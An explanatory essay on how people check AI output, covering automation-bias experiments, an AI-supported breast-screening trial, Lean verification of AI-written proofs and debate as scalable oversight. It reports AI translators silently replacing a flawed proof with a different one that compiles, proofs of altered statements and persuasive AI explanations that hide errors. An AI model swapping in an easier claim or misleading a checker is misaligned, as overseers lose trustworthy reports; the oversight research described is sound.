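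*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of Google's medical system AMIE, reports a more encouraging result. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented details, in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. The cardiologists overseeing the system mostly identified these, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall. The errors arose naturally, which makes the trial more realistic than those with planted errors, but the 6.5% includes only hallucinations the cardiologists noticed, so it may be too low.

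*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments on other kinds of work, including studies of wrong AI advice on nutrition, law-school admission problems and a difficult quiz, and a field experiment with management consultants. Researchers seem to have run few randomised trials in which they plant bugs in AI-written code and count how many programmers find them. This is a serious gap because code review is the largest organised effort to check AI output, and most of what researchers know about it concerns speed and workload.

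### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short of it when it was the AI. If people caught the AI's errors and left its correct answers alone, they would always do at least as well as the AI alone. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative tasks.

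Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots, but some later results follow the same pattern. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the doctors didn't benefit. They may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

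Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied this under-use of AI advice in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Online participants classified statements as true or false after seeing an AI system's estimate of the probability that each was true. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements with an estimate of 90% were true. Someone who simply follows an estimate of x will therefore be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. When the AI was confident, participants did worse than that. They put too much weight on their own judgment and made less effort.

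This result is compatible with Shaw and Nave's, although the two look like opposites. People may defer more to a chatbot that explains its answer than to a bare probability. In both experiments people had trouble telling when the AI was right, so they followed some wrong advice and rejected some good advice. Telling people to trust AI less would make them follow less wrong advice but also reject more good advice.

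In an experiment with GPT-4o, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate on those remaining cases added almost nothing. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they estimate the results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. People would still receive a substantial share of the cases, though a much smaller one, but the best division of work would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. Those estimates are for laypeople judging statements with known answers. An expert with information the AI lacks could still add a good deal.

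### Tests of remedies

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested money and feedback together, with 450 people. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They overruled wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. When the chatbot was wrong, they got 45.5% of questions right, compared with 30.7% in the control group. But they got 64.2% right on questions they answered without the chatbot, so wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by nearly 19 percentage points.

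Immediate feedback is also hard to provide at work, because someone has to know the right answer already. One way around this is to mix known errors into the work being checked. Airports add fake images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, which gives inspectors practice and lets them see threats more often.

Another remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested some of these with 199 people. The forcing functions reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers in food science, adds that forcing functions encourage people to reflect but don't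 show them where the error is.

Some displays of uncertainty can lead people to check an AI's wrong answers more often than its right ones, but people still often leave the wrong ones unchecked. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several displays. When people saw a measure of uncertainty for the whole answer, they reported searching the internet in 51% of cases where the AI was wrong and 40% where it was right. When they saw uncertainty about the individual relationships that the answer asserted, they clicked on sources in 20% of the wrong cases and 12% of the right ones. Word-by-word uncertainty made no significant difference.

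Doctors have benefited from a simpler signal. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of them. Some doctors also saw a note about ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three AI models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the advice, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effects of the note and the traffic light, and the light would help little with an error that all three models shared.

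In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about science. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI-written explanation. Average accuracy was similar, at 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation. People checked fastest with the explanation, taking 25 seconds per fact compared with 46 with the full article.

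But the similar averages hide very different mistakes. The groups accepted 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% of the facts respectively. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies roughly the following rates:

| What the checker saw | Wrong facts caught | Correct facts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% |

People with the explanations caught about half as many errors as people with the paragraphs, but were just as confident. The explanations were a hard test, though, because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but had instructed that AI to justify the answer it was given. A model instructed to look for faults might have done less harm.

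Which of these aids is better also depends on how common errors are. If the same rates held for 1,000 facts with only 20 errors, people given the paragraphs would catch about 16 errors and reject about 155 correct facts. People given the explanations would catch 8 errors and reject about 19 correct facts. The paragraphs would still be better for medical records, where a missed error can be dangerous, but perhaps not for a list of restaurant opening hours.

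### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. Two radiologists read every mammogram in standard screening, while in AI-supported screening an AI system helped decide how many radiologists would read each one. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear.

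*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists read the images without the marks before turning them on. They had instructions to call back women in the riskiest 1% for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

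The score sorted the women very effectively. Among the roughly 40,000 who had AI-supported screening by the interim report, the radiologists found one cancer for every 14 examinations with a score of 10, one for every 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and about one for every 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7. The AI therefore put most of the cancers into a small group that got a second reader, and the high base rate in that group made a radiologist's suspicion much more likely to be right. Since more than nine in ten examinations needed only one reader, the number of readings fell by 44%.

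Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They reasoned that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms if they knew an examination was low-risk, and miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high-risk. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, call this a "beneficial bias". In the full trial, AI-supported screening found 338 cancers and standard screening found 262, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765).

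The radiologists often overruled the AI, calling back only 38.9% of the women in its highest-risk group despite the instruction. They were well prepared to disagree with it, since nearly all had years of experience and most read more than 5,000 examinations a year. Sánchez suggests that the AI also helped because a mark on an image is easy to check. The radiologist can inspect the spot, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a plausible reason why AI helped here and not in the trial with GPT-4, but nobody has tested it.

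The trial also had an unusually reliable way to tell whether screening results were correct. Biopsies showed whether the women called back had cancer, and the researchers followed everyone for at least two years to find cancers that screening had missed. These "interval" cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard screening. The difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out a large increase in missed cancers.

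The rise in the detection rate from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and it overstates the benefit if some of these would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early cancers where this is the biggest worry, but the trial did not measure deaths. It also used only one AI system in one national programme. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection also rose with AI in Denmark, from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, and in Germany, from 5.7 to 6.7, though neither programme was a randomised trial.

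Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI once studies have shown it to be safe. This is most likely to happen with the examinations the AI rates as low-risk. Radiologists read 30,464 of these in the interim period and found six cancers. The trial had no group in which the AI cleared such examinations alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists' readings added.

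## Mathematics: computers check the proof, people check the statement

Researchers in the Swedish trial could count missed cancers because biopsies and two years of follow-up showed which women had the disease. There is no comparable test for a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose, so someone has to read it to find any mistakes. Mathematicians also have to watch for a less familiar problem with AI-written proofs, which may be correct but answer a different question from the one they asked.

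### 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of them. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave Aletheia 700 problems that the database listed as open. Aletheia is a Google DeepMind research agent that writes proofs in prose, checks them and revises them. The AI's own screening left 212 candidate solutions. Human reviewers shortlisted 27 and ultimately counted 13 problems as addressed.

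So about 6% of the candidates were useful, and the experts spent most of their effort on the rest. Many of the rejected proofs were correct, though. The reviewers judged 63 candidates technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the question Erdős had intended, and the other 50 proved something else.

Problem 75 shows how this can happen. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The graphs in question need uncountably many colours if no two joined points may share a colour. A strengthened version of the problem asks whether every finite piece of such a graph can still contain a large set of points with no lines between them. This version was also meant to limit how many points the whole graph has, but the posted wording left that limit out. Aletheia built a graph that exceeds the intended limit, so it answers the posted question but not the intended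 one. A referee who looked only for gaps in the logic would have missed this.

The logic also had a gap, which Feng and colleagues repaired by adding an assumption. They also point out that a 1982 paper Erdős co-wrote essentially contained the solution, and that Aletheia did not cite it.

The paper's abstract lists five of the 13 problems as having seemingly new solutions and eight as already solved in the literature. Feng and colleagues reclassified one problem as a rediscovery a week after they first posted the paper, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts only four new solutions. It is hard to be sure that nobody has already solved a problem, particularly an obscure one, and Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult.

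*From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because the 13 include both new proofs and successful literature searches, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were open. The figure is also a poor guide to what AI can do now. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that later models have solved many more Erdős problems. The lasting finding of the 700-problem study is that checking the logic and checking the question are separate jobs, and software has since taken over most of the logic checking.

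### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof is one that someone, in practice a computer, has checked all the way down to the axioms of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That is how Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it. Lean keeps the statement of a theorem apart from its proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, gives a very small example:

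`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`

The statement is the part between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after `by`. Here the proof is just `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean accept the theorem for now. Replacing it with `rfl`, which uses the rule that everything equals itself, gives a real proof.

Serious theorems have the same form, except that the proof may run to millions of lines. Lean turns those lines into a long formal object called a proof term. A small program, the kernel, then checks that every step of the term follows the rules and that the term proves the statement at the top. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course, describes this design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, and an AI system can make a thousand wild guesses, because a bad proof fails the check.

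People usually build a statement from definitions in Mathlib, a shared library of over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors. Translating a proof into a form a computer can check used to be very slow. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines.

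The kernel compares the proof with the statement. It has no access to what anyone meant by the statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard illustrates this in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with a few lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. In ordinary notation they define the claim that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The code compiles, but the claim is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers.

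This slip would do little damage, because a false statement has no proof and anyone who tried to write one would discover the error. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof and the only way to find the error is to read the statement.

### The October 2026 release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

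OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, which is why some sources count 719. By October 10 it had repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues think this is normal for mathematics at the frontier.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean works, because a single error accounts for all three withdrawals and more than half of all the papers had no code.

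Sources differ on how much of the release Lean had checked. Eigner and colleagues quote 42% of the main results, Buzzard says around 45% of the papers came with some code, and DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, report 162 machine-verified papers. These figures probably count different things, since 162 is 44% of the problems but only 22% of the manuscripts. OpenAI also said it would keep adding formalisations.

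The code's coverage matters more than its length. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not contain the paper's main theorem, proved or unproved. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is a respectable result and is proved in Lean, but isn't Lech's conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it was. It published code to go with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it released the papers before some formalisations were finished.

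At the other extreme, a 199-page paper presents a model's proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The theorem's Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. A mathematician who reads Lean can check the statement in minutes and then accept the theorem without opening the paper, which makes this an extreme case of the asymmetry of verification.

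Most of the release lies between these two cases. Four days later, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that many of the papers still hadn't gone through his tests, though he had no reason to think any would fail.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

Buzzard proposes four questions for anyone who hears that a computer has checked a theorem:

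1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Compiling a proof can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also run the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in principle delete his files.

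The third question is needed because a file can display a familiar theorem while relying on a leftover `sorry`, an extra axiom or a definition that someone has quietly changed. Comparator, a program listed on Lean's package site Reservoir, looks for these problems. The user supplies one file with only the statement and another with the proof. Comparator checks that every definition behind the statement is the same in both, and that the proof uses only axioms on an approved list.

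In 2026, Lean's kernel had a bug that let false proofs through. DeMillo and Lipton recount that it accepted a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about sequences of whole numbers, and that an independent checker called Nanoda also missed the error. Lean's latest version can run a proof through several kernels written by different people. A false proof would then have to get past all of them, which is possible but much less likely.

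All of this is work for machines, but comparing the Lean statement with the informal one is not. In one small test, that comparison turned up most of the problems. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an AI-written website's check of its own 26 Lean files using Buzzard's questions. Six kernels accepted every file, and two files needed small repairs to compile under the newest version of Lean. But 13 sentences on the site overstated what the files proved. AI agents did the reading, so that count may be too high or too low.

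### When the statement is thousands of lines long

Buzzard thinks a human Lean expert can usually tell quite easily whether a statement is the right one. The exceptions are theorems about objects that Mathlib does not yet define. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. The theorem lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, and the company Axiom has announced a formal proof. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. These definitions cover, among other things, the 26 sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

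He says that the best evidence for the statement, by far, is that Axiom's code proves it. This is less circular than it sounds, because if the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. But the proof is no evidence against a definition so loose that it lets in extra groups, since that would make the theorem easier to prove.

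Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much of this reading is left for people. They looked at ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, all with complete Lean proofs. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to about 56 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. OpenAI had put the statements in separate short files to make them easy to read. But those files contain 218 custom definitions where they might have used Mathlib's, and a reader has to compare each one with its standard meaning.

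One of the ten was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. Its statement is 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi say the right person could read it in an afternoon. That person would have to be a specialist in this kind of algebra, fluent in Lean and willing to spend time on another organisation's claim. OpenAI's records listed the reviewer as an AI agent. Within a day, a critic objected that the groups in the counterexample don't meet a condition in the conjecture. People then argued about the critic's algebra and about whether the critic was a person, and some asked chatbots to settle it. Four weeks later, no specialist had publicly read the statement and explained what it meant.

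The objection looks weak. Kallel and El Louadi say the Lean statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean has already checked a proof that the groups satisfy it. A specialist would still have to read the other local definitions, which is a much narrower job than refereeing the proof.

For contrast, Kallel and El Louadi describe OpenAI's disproof in May 2026 of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had verified themselves, and no dispute over correctness arose. Two cases from one company can't show which outcome is typical. Kallel and El Louadi also assume that the supply of qualified readers stays fixed for years, which may be too pessimistic, because once experts have checked a definition and added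 it to Mathlib, nobody has to check it again for the next theorem.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues describe any such check in terms of a claim, an artefact and a verdict. The claim is what the author wrote. The artefact is what the computer ran, such as a Lean theorem or a statistical script. The verdict is the result, for example "proof accepted". A good tool closes the gap between the artefact and the verdict, but no tool closes the gap between the claim and the artefact, because the tool checks only the artefact.

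Their framework also separates two kinds of fidelity. An artefact is faithful to the statement if it has the same objects, conditions and conclusion as the claim, down to the exact numbers. It is faithful to the argument if it also follows the author's reasoning. Checking whether a theorem is true requires only the first kind, but checking whether the published proof is right requires both.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how easily a proof can change when an AI translates it into Lean. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for a translation into Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the new proof, although the one they had asked ChatGPT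 to translate was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest version in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and a different derivation in Lean. The Lean code still proves the final theorem, and they accept that the theorem is correct, but they argue that the Lean check is no evidence that the paper's argument is correct.

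The drift comes partly from how these systems are trained and prompted. An AI told to produce Lean code that compiles will keep revising until the code compiles. If the original argument has a gap, the quickest way to succeed is to find a different argument.

### Why no program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Their example is a textbook with an endless numbered list of polynomial equations, each involving a number n and some unknowns. For one of these equations, the author defines N as the smallest n for which it has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

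The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. The equation x + y − n = 0, for example, has a solution for every n (x = n and y = 0), so there is no smallest n without a solution, and r is undefined. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. But Lean, by convention, defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. An AI that uses Lean's standard function therefore gets N = 0 and r = 1, the algebra works, and Lean accepts the proof of a theorem about a number that doesn't exist.

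To avoid this, a translator would have to determine whether N exists for any equation on the list. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can always tell whether a single equation of this kind has a solution. That question is as hard as the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop running. The translator's problem is harder still. Even with a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem, the translator could only try n = 0, then n = 1, and so on, stopping if it found an equation with no solution. If every equation had a solution, it would search forever without establishing that N doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues extend the construction to make the problem as hard as one likes.

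Eigner and colleagues conclude from this that a person has to stay in the loop, but the theorem alone doesn't support that conclusion.

The theorem is about every possible input, and most statements in mathematics are nothing like the textbook example. The theorem also applies to people, who have no general method for finding out whether N exists. But the author of a claim has the authority to say what it means, for example whether 0.37 is exact or rounded.

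Kallel and El Louadi have a better argument for the human role, which they take from the philosopher James Fetzer's 1988 work on computer programs. A machine can check that a formal statement matches an informal question only if it has a formal version of the question. But that version must also be checked against the informal question, which would take another formal version, and so on. The checking can end only when a person judges that a formal version means the same thing as the informal question.

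That rules out a formal check, but perhaps not an AI judge, which can compare two texts informally, as a person does. The results so far are mixed. In spring 2026 a group at Meta announced that it had translated much of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, relying mainly on other AI systems to check the meaning. Lean users quickly objected. One looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and said he could not find a single accurate one. But when Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the two Navier–Stokes estimates, it located each mismatch in a little over three minutes. They had told it where to look, and they confirmed the results by hand, which took much longer. AI seems useful for finding mismatches, but nobody has shown that it can be trusted when it reports none.

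### Four points of human decision

Eigner and colleagues want to reserve human attention for the decisions that need it. Before any tool runs, the person responsible states the claims, what would count as success, and any interpretation the software must not choose by default. The software then freezes the list of claims so it can't swap a hard claim for an easier one. Each tool works from the frozen wording, never from another tool's code. The AI then translates each artefact literally back into a sentence, and the person reviews those sentences and the interpretations the software chose.

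The next step is the audit, which compares artefacts with claims and logs every difference. One simple test that could catch many problems is to change one condition in the artefact and run the check again. If the check still passes although the condition was supposed to matter, the artefact never used that condition. For each difference, the person decides whether to try again, accept it with a label, change the claim openly, or stop and report failure. Finally, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms the record of who did what.

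If several verdicts fit a claim, the worst one counts. "Statement changed" is the worst, below "not proven", because readers would mistake a changed statement for an answer to the original question.

Eigner and colleagues ran the framework's tools on two short claims but did not run the audit on them. They have not measured how many mismatches the audit would find or how much time it would take. One AI also writes the code for all the tools, so it may misread a claim the same way each time, and the claim would then seem to need no human attention.

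Authors should find it easiest to check that a formal statement matches the theorem they intended, because they already know what the theorem is supposed to mean and only have to learn to read it in Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using AI and Lean to check his own papers, and gives instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model.

### Proof as a social process

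DeMillo and Lipton think this whole effort misunderstands what a proof is for. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it in other work. A proof too long and dull to read never goes through that process, and a machine's check can't take its place.

Their 2026 paper applies the argument to OpenAI's release. Proofs now take almost no effort to produce, but as much effort as ever to read. By publishing 722 manuscripts at once, OpenAI in effect asked mathematicians to drop their own research and act as unpaid content moderators. In return, a Lean check gives them a single bit of information, verified or not verified.

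Their best example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. Euler had a proof, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued over such cases for about a century before they worked out which solids the formula covers. They found the right definition by disputing the proof. A formal proof needs a fixed definition before it can start, and if no one reads the proof, no one can improve the definition this way.

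As a test, they propose that a company with an important result pick one theorem and send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it, defend the definitions and take questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts for talks at its meetings. A company that presented nonsense would lose its reputation, as a person would.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, argues that the 1979 paper was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the process would lead. Hales announced his proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. Referees could not certify it, but a machine eventually did. Mathematicians had come to accept the machine's check through their own social process.

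Some of DeMillo and Lipton's other claims are weak. They predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, which is hard to reconcile with Fermat's Last Theorem or Navier–Stokes. They treat OpenAI's withdrawn papers as a sign that the automated checking is fragile, but Lean had not checked those papers. They also consider an unreadable proof effectively useless. But Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the release already cite the zeta result, and that it turns many results that had depended on an unproved assumption into theorems. People can build on a theorem without understanding why it is true, as engineers often do.

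The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a milder view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He thinks of a proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who resists it, and of Lean as a mechanical sceptic. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but considers this basically an appeal to authority, and says he does not know they are true until he has studied them himself. Hardwig would still have called Friedman's belief rational. They differ over whether it amounts to knowledge, the choice Hardwig left to his readers.

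DeMillo and Lipton argue persuasively that a checked theorem is not yet a finished contribution to mathematics, but their argument is a much weaker reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

### Credit, importance and understanding

Lean checks a proof the same way whoever had the idea. Soon after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, there was little doubt that it was correct. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that mathematicians were angry anyway, partly over how OpenAI had obtained the result and who deserved credit for the ideas. A formal proof can't settle those questions, because it doesn't record where its ideas came from.

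Other credit problems arise without bad intent. Feng and colleagues worry about "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI reproduces an argument from its training data without citing anyone, perhaps with no record that would let people trace it. Friedman objects that OpenAI listed only itself as author on the October papers, which is very unusual in mathematics and hides the people who worked on them. Credit was handled better for the unit distance disproof. In reading the proof, the five mathematicians who rewrote it also traced its main ideas to earlier papers by named people.

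Eigner and colleagues suggest recording each time the human or the AI corrected the other. They refuse to reduce this record to a percentage because, they argue, one good idea and a thousand lines of code can't be measured in the same unit.

Lean also accepts a proof of 2 = 2 as readily as a proof of a theorem that took a century, so people or other systems have to decide which results matter. For the October release, AI systems made the first ranking too. Leech and colleagues mention that the release included apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had listed as most important.

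Understanding is the hardest of these to get from a checker. Avigad and colleagues, several of whom helped build Lean's library, call the prose version of the Navier–Stokes proof mostly incomprehensible and most of the October papers impenetrable. They hope to see nearly all of mathematics formalised and don't oppose AI, but they argue that a formal proof nobody uses is worth little, especially when the theorem was never in doubt. When the company Math, Inc. used AI to produce a formal proof of a result on packing spheres in eight dimensions, the team already working on a formal proof tried to clean up the AI's code, then found it easier to start again with AI's help.

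Buzzard had much the same reaction to Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem. He praised the achievement and is continuing his own formalisation of a more modern proof.

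## Debate and critique to help a human judge

Lean can check a 199-page proof once someone has written it in a language with exact rules. Medical opinions, legal advice and most factual claims can't be written that way, so a person has to judge them. That person often knows less about the subject than the AI system that produced them. Researchers call the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor "scalable oversight".

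People usually judge an AI system's answer by questioning the system about it. Researchers call this consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as this judge. It adds that in early experiments, judges often went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

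Two remedies add a model that looks for faults. In critique, a model points out flaws in an output and a person decides whether the flaws are real. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner.

### A debate turn by turn

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game between two models, Alice and Bob. Each sees a question and states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements. A judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and only that model wins. The game is mainly a way to train the models, which learn from the verdicts and after training can answer questions without a debate.

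One of the paper's examples, counting prime numbers, also works on a small scale. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 32. Bob gives the correct answer, 11, and Alice says 12. The judge knows what a prime is but doesn't want to test 32 numbers, so Alice has to give a separate count for each half of the range, and Bob says which half is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half until one number is left.

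| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her count for the lower half | Her count for the upper half | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 25–28 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 27 |

Alice now has to claim that 27 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 × 9, and Alice loses. Until then the judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up to the total. Alice could have put the error somewhere else, but if a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves must be wrong too. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 steps.

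Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how the same thing could happen in code review. One model submits a large change, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person can check which version the company runs without reading the rest of the change.

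A judge should end such a debate only when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. In another of the 2018 examples, Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds better. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge's preference could change at each turn.

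### Perfect players and a perfect judge

Irving and colleagues also proved a result about how much a limited judge could learn from such debates. They replaced the person with a program, H, that runs in "polynomial time", meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, H can answer only the questions in a class called P. If a model supplies an answer and H merely checks it, as with a completed sudoku, H can handle a class called NP. In a debate, Alice's answer to a question q stands if

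∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

In words, Alice can open with a statement x₀ and then answer whatever Bob replies, turn after turn, until H decides in her favour. If the number of turns can grow with the question, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

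The game of Go shows why this is plausible. A beginner can't tell whether a champion's opening move is good, but can count the score after two champions have played the game to the end.

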